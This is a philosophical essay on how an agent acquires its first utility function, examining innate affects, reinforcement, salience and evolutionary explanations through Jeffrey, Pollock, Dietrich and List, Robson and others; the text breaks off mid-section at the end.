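# Where an agent's first utility function comes from: innate drives, reinforcement and salience

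## The problem of the first utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or propositions, with higher numbers for those an agent wants more. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, given the agent's beliefs. Decision theorists have worked out in detail how an agent should act once it has a utility function, but they have written much less about how it gets its first one. The bootstrapping problem is that an agent with no utilities cannot choose its first ones by weighing outcomes, because weighing outcomes requires utilities.

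The problem is still open. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the cognitive neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav, reports that he asked experts on goal-directed behavior in several fields how goals get selected, and they all said they didn't know. Researchers can usually avoid the question because the experimenter supplies the goal in a laboratory task.

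### Utility and expected utility

The things that carry utility are propositions, meaning possible states of the world. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of an agent who ultimately cares about only two things, being free from pain and being admired, and who treats both as all-or-nothing. That leaves four combinations, to which she assigns these numbers:

- free from pain and admired: 5
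- in pain and admired: 1
- free from pain and not admired: 0
- in pain and not admired: −5

Suppose she is deciding whether to run a marathon. Running will certainly hurt, and she thinks it 90% likely that people will admire her for it. The expected utility of running is the average of the results' utilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If she stays at home, she will feel no pain and has perhaps a 5% chance of admiration anyway, so the expected utility is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25, and she chooses to run. If her confidence in being admired for running drops to 80%, the expected utility of running falls to −0.2 and she stays at home, although nothing she ultimately cares about has changed.

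The four numbers in the list are her intrinsic utility function. Each combination settles everything she cares about, so her beliefs have no part in it. The utility of running is derived: it depends on the four numbers and also on what she believes. Richard Jeffrey found the general rule in the 1960s. If S₁ to Sₙ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and Cr stands for credence (degree of belief), then

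U(A) = U(A and S₁) × Cr(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × Cr(Sₙ given A).

The credences are conditional on A because otherwise any unlikely prospect would get a utility near zero merely for being unlikely.

A utility weight is the number that one feature contributes to total utility. In this example, freedom from pain contributes 5 if nobody admires her and 4 if people do, so its weight depends slightly on whether she is admired. In simpler cases, the weights are fixed and add up to the total.

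Jeffrey's rule lets an agent calculate the utility of everything else from the four basic numbers, but it doesn't restrict those four numbers. Someone who assigned 5 to pain and −5 to comfort could follow the rule perfectly. David Hume held much the same view of basic desires, and thought it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If that is right, consistency can't explain where the 5, 1, 0 and −5 came from.

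### Why representation theorems do not help

A reader who knows some economics may object that utilities come from preferences. Economists once largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they treated preference as a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to build numerical utilities out of preferences. Their results, called representation theorems, show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some utility function represents them.

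Von Neumann's method is the easier one to follow. It starts with two rewards, *a* and *b*, where the agent prefers *b*, and sets U(*a*) = 0 and U(*b*) = 1. These two numbers are a convention, like calling the freezing point of water 0 degrees. To find the utility of a reward *c* that lies between them, we offer the agent a choice between *c* and lotteries over *a* and *b*. If she is indifferent between *c* and a lottery that yields *a* with probability 4/5 and *b* with probability 1/5, then U(*c*) = 1/5. The method works only if she can rank any two options, her rankings contain no cycles, and they meet a few further conditions.

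Ramsey did not need known probabilities. He looked for a proposition N that the agent doesn't care about, such as "the number of stars is even", and for which she is indifferent between "*a* if N, *b* if not" and "*b* if N, *a* if not". Her indifference shows that she gives N a credence of one half. He could then use N to find the midpoint between any two rewards, build a scale of utility, and work out her credence in other propositions from the gambles she accepts. Leonard Savage's more complicated theorem of 1954 also starts from preferences.

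*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that all of this runs expected utility theory backwards, inferring the agent's desires from its choices. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, likewise reads Ramsey as solving a measurement problem in which the agent's ranking of all prospects is already available. Measuring an agent's desires in this way does not create them.

The method doesn't work for an agent that has no preferences yet. If the agent is indifferent between all rewards, it prefers no *b* to *a*, so the procedure can't get past the first step. Such an agent has a utility function that assigns everything the same number, but that function favors no action over any other. If the agent has no ranking at all, not even indifference, the theorems don't apply to it.

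### The regress

Could the agent simply choose a utility function? Here is what happens if it tries to do so by expected utility.

1. The agent considers two candidates. Function W puts 1 on warmth and 0 on music, and function M does the reverse.
2. Adopting a function is an act, so the agent has to compare what would follow. Adopting W would lead to a warm, silent life, and adopting M to a cold life full of music.
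3. To put numbers on these two lives the agent needs a utility function. By W's numbers, adopting W scores 1 and adopting M scores 0. By M's numbers it is the other way round. Each candidate wins by its own count.
4. The agent could break the tie with some other function, J, that it already has. But then it was never without utilities, and one has to ask how it got J.
5. If it chose J by expected utility, it used a still earlier function to do so, and the same question applies to that one.

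Choosing a utility function by expected utility requires already having one. An agent with a finite past can't have made infinitely many such choices, so it can't have chosen its first utility function this way.

Formal work on agents that rewrite themselves also assumes an initial utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines agents that select their own next utility function, and distinguishes those that evaluate the future by their current function from those that evaluate it by the future one. Each sequence of utility functions begins with u₁, which the analysis takes as given and uses to score the agent's performance.

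A similar regress appears in the debate on free will. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person who chooses how to be must already have some principles of choice, P1. To be responsible for P1, she must have chosen them too, using earlier principles P2, and so on without end. He is writing about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a conscious, reasoned choice at every stage. An agent needs much less than that to have utilities. Strawson allows that people can change themselves, but argues that heredity and early experience fix where they start and shape how they try to change and how far they succeed.

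Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, accepts part of this. She imagines a person with exactly three values who wants to check one of them without presupposing it. The person can ask whether someone who held only the other two ought to hold the third as well. But the person holds all three, so the answer has no bearing on what she should value. Callard proposes that someone working toward a new value acts on an imperfect grasp of it, and that her efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the person she is trying to become. This seems a good description of a student learning to love classical music. It is less useful for the bootstrapping problem, because the student already has many desires, and those can explain what causes her to acquire the new value.

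### Four ways to stop it

If the first function was not chosen by expected utility, something else produced it. The four broad candidates are inheritance, a kind of learning that needs no utilities, reason alone, and an arbitrary start. Existing work addresses parts of the question. In *Evaluative Cognition*, John Pollock gave values two jobs, selecting goals and deciding between plans. Franz Dietrich and Christian List modeled how preferences form.

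The simplest source of a first utility function is inheritance. An animal is born with some reactions, and these supply the function's first weights. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield accept that dedicated mechanisms exist for physiological drives such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that such mechanisms account for everything people value. For example, a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam, and it is hard to see how a fixed inborn rule would cover that.

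Learning can stop the regress only with help, most obviously from inheritance. Reinforcement can change what an animal does without the animal comparing any outcomes, because actions that had good results become more frequent. But something has to make those results good. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of this process, describes how rewards shape behavior but not where the rewards come from. In machine learning, the researcher writes the reward function by hand. No one does this for an animal in nature. The taste of an apple reaches it as one more sensation, which the animal itself has to treat as good. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

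Reason alone might supply the first utility function. Strawson quotes Kant on the character that man "himself creates", and some philosophers in Kant's tradition think that reason contains moral truths much as it contains mathematical ones. But consistency does not determine the basic numbers, as Jeffrey's rule illustrates, so reason would have to supply more than consistency, and Hume denied that it could. Callard adds that, even if Hume was wrong, someone can conclude that they ought to value something without yet valuing it. A newborn also cannot yet reason about what to value.

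If chance set the first weights, the regress stops, because a chance event is not a choice. Strawson says that random factors can't make anyone responsible for what they are, and that seems right, but such factors could still cause people to be what they are. However, this explanation conflicts with the evidence, because if chance set the weights, two newborns of the same species should begin with unrelated likes and dislikes.

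### Where weights come from and whether they are right

The question of what produced an agent's weights is causal, and it is separate from whether they are the right weights to have. The word "source" tends to blur the two questions.

Wei Dai's *Outline of Possible Sources of Values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a broad list that includes gods and other people, a person's actual behavior and the behavior one would predict in other situations, habits and reinforcement, explicit reasoning, and intuitions about particular cases or about morality in general. One commenter objected that "source" could mean three things here: how a person finds out what her values are, what kind of fact makes a value judgment true, or what causes people to value things. These can differ, as on a traditional Kantian view, where people discover morality by conscious thought but the facts that make it true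 lie outside any human mind. The commenter thought that evolved and cultural intuitions, reworked by conscious thought, cause people's values, and that no facts make value judgments true.

The bootstrapping problem is about what causes an agent to have its first utility function. If evolution gave infants a dislike of pain, that would explain why they avoid it, but it wouldn't show whether pain is bad. Wei Dai also warned in the discussion that "utility function" can refer to many things, including the function that represents a person's observed choices and the one she would settle on after very long thought. The first utility function is whatever weighting an agent actually uses when it begins to choose, which is different from both of these.

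### Reward, pleasure and welfare

Three other quantities are easy to confuse with utility.

Reward is the signal that drives learning after an event, and a reward function is the rule that assigns it. (Some psychologists also use "reward function" for the values an agent gives to outcomes when it decides.) Reward is distinct from utility, a point *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* summarizes as "Utility ≠ Reward". A child who tastes an unfamiliar sweet fruit gets a reward from it before she has assigned the fruit any utility. A woman may care a great deal that her grandchildren do well after her death, when no reward can reach her. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions against assuming that an artificial agent adopts the reward function of its training as its own utility function, and counts a theory that could predict the utility function from the training process among the advances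 still to be made.

Pleasure is a feeling, and utility covers whatever moves an agent, felt or not. A mother may knowingly accept hardship for her children. Psychological hedonists reply that she must expect to feel better for it. They may be right about humans, but that would be an empirical finding and wouldn't follow from the meaning of "utility". There is some reason to distinguish pleasure from utility even in simple animals. One theory that Juechems and Summerfield describe distinguishes liking a food from wanting it, and holds that hunger increases the wanting.

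Welfare is how well things go for the agent. Someone in an abusive relationship may want above all to please her partner. Pleasing him then has high utility for her, even though it is against her interest.

### The four claims

Another commenter on Wei Dai's post sketched an answer to the causal question. People find some sensory patterns desirable or undesirable from the start and others neutral. The neutral ones gain a secondary value when people connect them with the others, as when a runner comes to enjoy running because it did her good before. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that people can also care about the well-being of strangers in a distant city, which doesn't affect their own senses. The commenter answered that a vivid description of the city would call up images that make the listener happy or sad. Such concern may well begin that way, but this doesn't explain why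 anyone would want the strangers to actually be well, rather than just to hear that they are.

The answer examined here is more specific than that sketch. It consists of four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

**Innate affects set the first weights.** An innate affect is a positive or negative reaction to a stimulus or bodily state that is present before any learning about it. If sweetness already pleases a newborn and pain already distresses it, the newborn can make choices without first having to choose what to value.

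**Operant learning spreads the weights to new things.** Operant learning is a change in how often an agent performs an action, caused by the action's consequences. The claim is that it changes the agent's ends as well as its habits, so that things which were neutral at first, such as a parent's approval, can become ends the agent seeks for their own sake.

**Salience stands in for considered probabilities.** Calculating expected utility requires credences as well as utilities, and a very young agent has had no chance to work out any credences. On this claim, the agent's choices give the most weight to the possible outcomes that most capture its attention, however likely they are.

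Physical well-being starts with a positive weight. The agent is disposed to favor being fed, warm and uninjured before it has learned anything about these states. This means that the agent wants them, which is a stronger claim than that they are good for it. Other considerations can later outweigh physical well-being, as when a runner accepts the pain of a marathon to be admired.

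## Philosophical accounts of where starting values come from

John Pollock, an epistemologist who also designed artificial reasoners, asked where an agent could get its values. In *Evaluative Cognition* he treats this partly as an engineering problem, because an agent's values have to fit in its memory, whatever form they take.

### Why an agent would store numbers

An agent can pick a goal knowing only that some state is worth having, but it needs numbers to choose between plans by expected utility. The representation theorems show how to derive such numbers from a ranking. Pollock argues that no real agent could store the ranking and work out the numbers when it needs them, because the ranking would be far too long.

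The ranking is long because it has to cover combinations of features as well as single ones. An agent chooses between whole situations, and a situation might be warm, noisy and lonely all at once. If only 30 features matter to the agent, and each can be present or absent, there are 60 simple conditions and 2⁶⁰ possible sets of them, more than a billion billion. Pollock cites an estimate that human memory holds about a billion bits. He also thinks that at least 150 features must matter to a real person, which gives 300 conditions and about 2³⁰⁰ combinations. That is roughly 10⁹⁰, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

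This count includes impossible combinations, such as warm and not warm. Without them, each feature is present, absent or unmentioned, and the total falls to 3¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁷¹. No brain could hold that many items either, so the argument still works.

If the agent stores a number for each of the 300 conditions and adds them up to value a combination, it needs about 300 entries. A ranking doesn't allow this shortcut. Someone who prefers tea to a biscuit, and a biscuit to a walk, may or may not prefer tea alone to a biscuit and a walk together. If the three are worth 5, 3 and 1 to her, she takes the tea. If they are worth 5, 4 and 3, she takes the biscuit and the walk, even though her ranking of the single items is the same.

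Values don't always add. Pollock's example is eating vanilla ice cream just after a dill pickle. An agent might store 10 for the ice cream and 2 for the pickle, but the two in succession are not worth 12, so the agent stores a separate number for the combination, perhaps 1, which overrides the sum. When entries overlap, the agent subtracts the value of the part they share. If a picnic is worth 4, a picnic with friends 9 and a picnic in the sun 7, adding 9 and 7 would count the picnic twice, so the agent subtracts 4 and values a sunny picnic with friends at 12.

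To explain why values should add, Pollock appeals to the way people reason about causes. Unless they have learned otherwise, they assume that a cause which works in one situation will also work in a more complicated one. If warmth and music each make someone like her situation more, she can expect to like it more still when she has both. This is only a default, and an agent could cope with many exceptions between pairs of conditions, since 300 conditions form only 44,850 pairs. But if every larger combination were an exception too, the table of numbers would be as long as the ranking, and adding values would no longer reduce what the agent has to store.

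The argument also has a gap. It rules out a ranking stored as a list, but an agent can produce a ranking from a short rule. For example, it could always take the warmer option, break ties by choosing the quieter one, and so on through 150 features. That rule ranks every combination without using numbers. But the agent can't use it to decide whether a likely small gain is better than an unlikely large one, so Pollock can reply that it doesn't help with choosing between plans. His conclusion that preferences follow from something like utility weights seems right for any agent that makes such trade-offs.

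### Likings as the source of the numbers

Pollock thinks that writing the 300 numbers into an artificial agent would work only for a simple agent in a narrow environment. An agent can't value democracy without the concept of democracy, which requires knowing a good deal about the world. Even the concept of "mother" may be too complex to build in. An agent with all the necessary knowledge built in would fail whenever the world differed from its built-in model. So a sophisticated agent has to acquire most of its values as it acquires its concepts.

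An agent can't learn its stored values from the facts. Some philosophers think there are objective goods, and Pollock doesn't deny it, but he says nobody has plausibly explained how an agent could learn about them. He concludes that the stored values come from a more basic kind of value.

Pollock looks at how people can be wrong about what they want. A woman might long to travel abroad, then find when she goes that the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being surrounded by strangers speaking another language frightens her. If she noticed this and still wanted to travel, we would call her irrational. She might also fail to notice, and for some years sincerely tell people that she likes foreign travel although she has never enjoyed a trip. So a person can be wrong both in what she desires and in what she thinks she likes. Pollock calls a liking for a kind of thing, such as travel or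 Greek food, a feature-liking. He distinguishes it from situation-liking, which is how much a person likes her situation while she is in it.

Situation-liking is a feeling that comes in degrees. It needn't be about anything, just as someone can feel happy without being happy about something. It can also change when a person's beliefs don't. A man in the dentist's chair likes his situation less than he will tomorrow, although his beliefs about the filling will be the same. Pollock treats situation-liking as the final test of desires and feature-likings. He compares his view to Jeremy Bentham's claim that happiness is the only thing good in itself, though Pollock is describing how people evaluate things rather than what is valuable.

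Situation-liking varies from moment to moment, so Pollock treats it as the rate at which an agent gains value. The value of a whole course of events is the total over time:

value = ∫ (situation-liking at t) dt, from the moment of acting until the end of the agent's life.

The utility weight that an agent stores for a feature is the total change in liking that it expects the feature to cause. Suppose an hour at the dentist's has a liking of −2, and the filling then raises the patient's liking by 0.1 in each of the next hundred hours. The visit is worth −2 + 10 = 8. The agent learns its utility weights from situation-liking, which therefore plays much the same role as reward.

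In Pollock's account, the process starts with hunger, thirst, fatigue, sexual arousal and pain, which affect how much an agent likes its situation before it has any beliefs about them. As the agent acquires beliefs, conditioning makes some of them affect its liking too. Pollock admits that conditioning is a crude tool that psychologists once overused, but he can't see what else could connect a bodily feeling to a belief. An abstract idea like democracy can gain value only through a long causal chain leading back to the body. This ends the regress, since no agent has to choose to dislike being hungry.

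He allows for a few other inborn preferences. A field mouse seems to be born afraid of a hawk's shadow, which is possible because a shape is a simple enough concept to be innate. Concepts of the agent itself and of others like it might also be innate, because the agent's nature stays the same wherever it lives. He suggests that human feelings about property and revenge could rest on such concepts. This is a large exception to the claim that complex values must be learned, and he doesn't explain how it would work.

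The agent must also be able to find out how much it likes things. People don't find numbers when they look inward, but Pollock thinks they can still judge how much more they like one thing than another, just as they can see that one line is twice as long as another. To evaluate making a sandwich, a hungry person imagines walking to the kitchen, making the sandwich and eating it, and notices how much she likes each part. A fast mental process then combines these likings with rough probabilities. Pollock thinks methods like Ramsey's might make such judgments more precise, as rulers do for length. But measuring values requires an earlier, rougher sense of them, just as making the first ruler required being able to judge by eye that it stayed the same length.

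Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, agrees that people can tell whether they like situation A more than B by a larger margin than they like C more than D. But he doubts that the further, rather complicated assumptions needed to turn these comparisons into a numerical scale hold.

False beliefs also raise a difficulty. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Pollock says that such a machine could make him very happy by convincing him that he had found a unified theory of physics, but he wants to find the theory, not just to think he has. He answers that people should go by how much they would like their situation if they knew the truth about it. This also helps with the woman who wants her grandchildren to flourish after she dies. The total in Pollock's formula stops at her death, so their later lives count only through how much she likes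 her situation before then, but the correction would at least count against a plan that only deceived her about their prospects. However, the correction is a rule for adults who can reflect on their beliefs, so it does not apply to a newborn who simply dislikes being hungry.

Hitchcock makes broader complaints about an earlier version of the theory, in Pollock's book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995). He prefers it to older models that include only beliefs, desires and intentions, but calls it solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. It is solipsistic because the agent never talks with other agents, and unsocial because the agent can't belong to a family, a club or a country that makes decisions as a group. It is egoistic because all the agent's reasoning aims to make the world more to its own liking. Hitchcock grants that such an agent can care about others. Most parents, for example, would like their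 situation less if their baby were sick, and not just because of the inconvenience. But nothing in the theory would make it irrational for a parent not to mind, and Hitchcock concludes that, morally speaking, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster."

The charge of egoism is a serious objection to a theory of rationality, but it matters less for the bootstrapping problem. If infants do begin with values that depend only on how they themselves feel, a theory is right to imply this, even if it is unappealing. The charge of solipsism seems more damaging here, because children learn much of what they value from other people. *Evaluative Cognition* answers only a small part of this charge. Pollock remarks that a young agent needs adults to protect and tutor it while it learns what hurts, but he doesn't say how the tutoring affects its values.

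Hitchcock also notes that the strength of an inborn drive does not always match its utility weight. Hunger and thirst can push an agent toward an act much harder than its total expected liking would justify. For example, a castaway with little water may have a fierce desire to drink it all now and only a weak desire to ration it. In Pollock's 1995 theory, however, people have built-in dispositions to relieve hunger and avoid pain, and Pollock seems to assume that the strength of the resulting desires matches the expected value of satisfying them.

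### When a new consideration reverses a preference

On Pollock's account, people mostly change their preferences because they learn something about what they like. But preferences can also change without any learning. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain this by letting preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to the agent at the time. They call these properties motivationally salient. Motivational salience is a basic notion in their model, distinct from the power to capture attention, and they leave it to psychologists to say whether attention, understanding, emotion or mere awareness makes a property salient.

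Their model contains a set M of the properties that are salient at the moment, and a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent's preferences are property-based if there is a single weighing relation such that, for every possible M and any options x and y,

the agent with salient properties M prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if and only if {P in M: x has P} ≥ {P in M: y has P}.

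In other words, cross out every property that isn't salient and compare what is left of each option.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. An agent might rank these combinations, from best to worst, as sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, and neither. She is then offered a chocolate cake, which is sweet but unhealthy, and an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet.

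- If only sweetness is salient, the comparison is between "sweet" and nothing, and she prefers the chocolate cake.
- If health becomes salient as well, the comparison is between "sweet" and "healthy", and she prefers the oat cake.
- If neither property is salient, she compares nothing with nothing and doesn't care which she gets.

Her weighing relation stays the same throughout. She may also have known all along that the chocolate cake was unhealthy, so the model differs from one in which new information changes her mind. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who refuses to go into a bar. He knows what wine is like, but he predicts that once he is inside, its tempting properties will become salient and he will want to drink. After he leaves, he may again prefer not to. Learning can't easily explain such repeated switching, because people don't normally unlearn things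 when they leave a bar.

Dietrich and List argue that their model, despite its flexibility, makes predictions once one adds an assumption about what can be salient. If at most three properties can be salient at once, for example, an agent can sort her options into no more than eight groups, because three properties have eight combinations. They also prove that, given a condition on which sets of properties can be salient together, preferences are property-based exactly when they meet two requirements. The agent must be indifferent between options whose salient properties are the same, and her preference between two options must not change when a property that neither of them has becomes salient.

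The model doesn't explain why "sweet" ranks above the empty set of properties. Dietrich and List mention in passing that an agent forms preferences by taking on a weighing relation "in the first place", but then treat the relation as fixed. This moves the bootstrapping problem from preferences to the weighing relation. An agent for whom no properties are salient assigns every outcome the same utility. To get beyond that state, some property has to become salient and count for or against an option. One of Dietrich and List's examples suggests how this could happen. After a bout of gallstones, a person stops choosing food for its rich taste and starts choosing it for its healthiness, presumably because the gallstones hurt.

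The storage argument also applies here, because a ranking of every combination of 150 properties has 2¹⁵⁰ entries, about 10⁴⁵, which is too many for anyone to store as a list. Dietrich and List can accept this, since on the thinnest reading of their account the weighing relation only describes how the agent is disposed to choose. But something more compact must then produce that disposition, and Pollock's stored numbers could do so. The two accounts fit together fairly well, with likings setting the weights and the situation determining which weights count.

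### Preferences from past choices

In *Learning What to Want*, Srivastava and Schrater (2015) propose that an agent can learn its preferences from a record of its past choices, without ever assigning options any hedonic utility, meaning an amount of pleasure. They object that most models of how preferences form assume what they are supposed to explain, because these models treat value as a signal that already exists in the environment and explain only how the agent detects it.

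For each past choice, the agent remembers the context, the available options, and whether each option was acceptable there. Acceptable is a yes-or-no matter. It doesn't mean best, and a person might have taken something just because it was closest to hand. When the agent faces a new set of options o, it estimates how likely option x is to be acceptable, giving more weight to the past contexts c that the new set brings to mind:

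desirability of x = Σ P(acceptable given x, c) × P(x given c) × P(c given o) ÷ Σ P(x given c) × P(c given o),

where both sums run over the remembered contexts. It then chooses the option with the highest result.

They apply this to a diner in a thought experiment by R. Duncan Luce. The diner chooses salmon over steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs. The frog legs suggest a better chef, and he trusts only a good chef with steak. Suppose that in his experience salmon has been acceptable 70% of the time in poor restaurants and 30% in good ones, with the figures for steak reversed. If the longer menu makes him 60% confident that this restaurant is good, salmon scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 and steak scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Fixed values for salmon and steak could not produce this switch.

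Srivastava and Schrater also prove that such an agent will sometimes behave exactly as if it had a stable utility function. This happens if its preferences are the same in every context and contain no cycles, and if, for any two options, it has met each without the other equally often. So stable, consistent choices don't show that an agent stores utilities, which challenges Pollock's account. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that their agent needs accurate probabilities, which people often lack, and that it would have to consult 1,999 earlier trips before choosing its route to work for the 2,000th time.

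An account that derives preferences from past choices has to explain the first choice, when the agent has no record to consult and every option is equally desirable. If the agent chose at random and counted whatever it chose as acceptable, its first preferences would be accidents that later choices reinforce. An infant who happened to grab a hot pan would become more inclined to grab hot pans. To prevent this, something other than the infant's earlier choices has to mark the pan as unacceptable. Srivastava and Schrater say that even an infant recognizes a harmful stimulus such as an injection, and that biological signals, followed by parents' guidance, can show what is acceptable. They then set these sources aside to study the effects of an existing history.

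The experiments Srivastava and Schrater cite also show preferences changing without explaining where they came from. Egan and colleagues found three colors of candy that capuchin monkeys liked equally well. After a monkey chose one color over a second, it tended to prefer the third color to the one it had passed over. Its choice had apparently changed its preferences, as one would expect if animals learn from their choices, but it already liked candy. Vlaev and colleagues found that people paid more to avoid a medium electric shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe. This doesn't explain why people would pay anything to avoid a shock. Srivastava and Schrater's account doesn't need graded amounts of pleasure, but it still needs an initial yes-or-no judgment, which is itself a simple utility function that assigns 1 to whatever is acceptable and 0 to everything else.

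### Feeling or reason

Pollock's likings belong to an old tradition that places the origin of desires in feeling. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives a modern version and finds the idea in Aristotle, Hobbes and both James and John Stuart Mill. Instrumentalism is the view that people can be more or less rational in their choice of means but not in their choice of ends. Fehige proposes that something is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her, even if she isn't thinking of it now. A father fixing a dripping tap still loves his children, because he would be pleased if he stopped to think of them doing well. The stronger the pleasure, the stronger the desire, so the account covers how much a person wants something as well as whether she wants it.

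Fehige's definition has obvious counterexamples. Someone might be pleased by a thought only because of a drug, or be in such a foul mood that nothing pleases her. Fehige refines the definition to exclude such cases, for instance by asking how she would feel when sober and undisturbed, or whether she would be happier picturing the thing than picturing its absence. He says that refinements like these can exclude any problem case. This protects the definition but makes it harder to tell what would count against it.

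Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, is more interested in how desires first appear. She thinks that to desire something is to feel that going for it makes sense, and that a child can have this feeling before she has the concept "good". This feeling is not a belief, since an exhausted mother may for a moment want to drown her screaming baby without believing that this would be good. Children learn the word "good" from cases where they already have the feeling, as when a parent gives a toddler juice and says how good it is. Later the parent says the same about broccoli. The toddler, who dislikes broccoli, is puzzled, and her curiosity leads her toward the idea that there can be reasons she doesn't feel.

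Hawkins, though, thinks newborns have only drives and reflexes, not desires, because a desire needs an object and newborns can't yet single one out and think about it. Fehige's definition has a similar consequence, since a newborn can hardly picture a state of affairs fully and vividly. Innate affects could still set the first weights, because a drive can favor one outcome over another before the agent can think about either. But if newborns have no desires, a theory of desire can't explain the first utility function, and something like Pollock's bodily likings has to come earlier.

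Immanuel Kant is the best-known opponent of instrumentalism. As Dietrich and List describe him, he accepted that reason shows people how to achieve their ends, but thought that it also lets them judge the ends themselves, by asking whether everyone could adopt them. An instrumentalist can reply that this test applies only to ends people already have. It might rule out a man's aim of getting rich by lying, but he must already want to be rich for the test to apply.

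A better argument for rationalism draws on Thomas Nagel's distinction, which Hawkins accepts, between desires that simply come over people and desires they have because they see a reason for them. A man of thirty may feel nothing when he imagines himself at eighty, cold and short of money, yet still recognize that his misery then will matter as much as his misery does now, and begin to save. His judgment seems to come first, and any feeling afterward. If every end had to begin in feeling, his indifference would leave him nothing to save for, which is hard to believe. Hitchcock's example of an indifferent parent raises the same worry about ends that concern other people.

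The affect theorist's best answer is that the young man knows cold and poverty are bad because he has been cold and disliked it. If he had never disliked anything, learning that he would one day be cold would give him no more reason to act than learning that he would one day be left-handed. Fehige could add that the man is not picturing old age vividly enough. A rationalist can accept the point about cold and still insist that reason, not feeling, extended the man's concern with present misery to misery decades away.

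That may be correct, and if so, some adult ends come from reason. But the young man's reasoning started from a dislike of cold that he had before he could reason.

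## Evolutionary theory and the weight on physical well-being

A dislike of cold that precedes reasoning probably comes from evolution. But natural selection could have produced an animal that moves toward warmth without wanting anything, as a thermostat turns on a heater without wanting a warm room. An evolutionary account therefore has to explain both why animals have utilities at all and why they want physical comfort.

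### Why selection would produce utilities

The economist Arthur Robson argues that utilities let an animal combine what it inherited from its ancestors with what it observes. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner can't watch the daily work, so she gives the manager an incentive and leaves the decisions to him. Selection has no plans, but the comparison illustrates that inborn traits reflect conditions that lasted for many generations, while only the animal can respond to conditions that change from week to week.

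The main example is an animal that has to choose which foods to look for and where. Suppose its reproductive success depends on the amount of fish it gets multiplied by the amount of berries, so it needs both. In an hour it can find 0.4 units of berries, or catch 0.6 units of fish in the river or 0.2 in the lake. If it spends half of each hour on berries and half at the river, it gets 0.2 units of berries and 0.3 of fish, which multiply to 0.06. An animal with a fixed instinct to fish in the lake gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The benefit of a mixed diet lasts for thousands of generations, so selection can build in a taste for one, but the river may dry up next year, so the animal has to find the best fishing spot itself. If the river had stayed the best spot for long enough, selection could have fixed the whole routine, and the animal would not have needed utilities.

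Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider the extreme alternative of an animal born with a correct action for every situation. They reject it because an animal that draws conclusions from what it sees is probably more efficient than one that carries an immense list of instructions, though they call this argument speculative.

Such a list grows quickly even for a simple task. An animal that chooses between 100 foods, two at a time, can face 4,950 pairs (Robson, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, 2001). It could have an instruction for each pair, or it could have a utility for each food and always take the food with the higher one. As with Pollock's argument about storage, a ranked list of the 100 foods would work just as well until amounts and chances matter, as they do for the animal dividing its time between fish and berries. In *Why Would Nature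 Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson finds that a simple rule of thumb with the right utility function adapts quickly to gambles with unknown odds, without using any beliefs about probabilities.

The philosopher David Spurrett starts from the demands of controlling a body. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) points out that an animal's actions use up resources such as energy, water and time, can put it in danger, and bring different kinds of return, such as food, rest and mates. A reflex can deal with a single danger. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, which works because enough of those gusts come from predators. But most animals use the same body parts for many purposes. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines a creature like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage each for drinking, eating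 and scratching its head. Its body would soon have no room for more appendages. A real animal has one set of legs, which can carry it to the water or to the food but not to both at once.

Preferences solve this problem by ranking the available actions, given the state of the animal and its surroundings. When the animal is dehydrated, actions that lead to water move up the ranking. Ranking drinking against eating, resting and hiding requires a common currency, and Spurrett thinks utility fits this role.

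He also argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. His evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how good each action is in each state without learning what the action will lead to. On some problems such programs come close to the best possible behavior. Spurrett warns that programmers often simplify the task, for instance by giving a chess program the exact position of every piece. The programs also need a reward signal, so although they show that an agent can have preferences without a model of the world, they don't show that it can have them without a source of value.

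These arguments concern what would be useful and don't show what actually happened. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behavior looks somewhat different once those ideas are taken seriously. Spurrett himself says that no organism represents the values of its options completely and consistently. Still, it seems plausible that selection would produce utilities where a need stays the same for many generations but the best way of meeting it keeps changing, as with hunger. A reflex is enough where the best response is also constant, as with blinking.

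### Why food counts as well as offspring

Selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but it also makes them want things such as food for their own sake, not only as a means to reproduce. Robson argues that this is because an individual sees too few births to learn what causes them.

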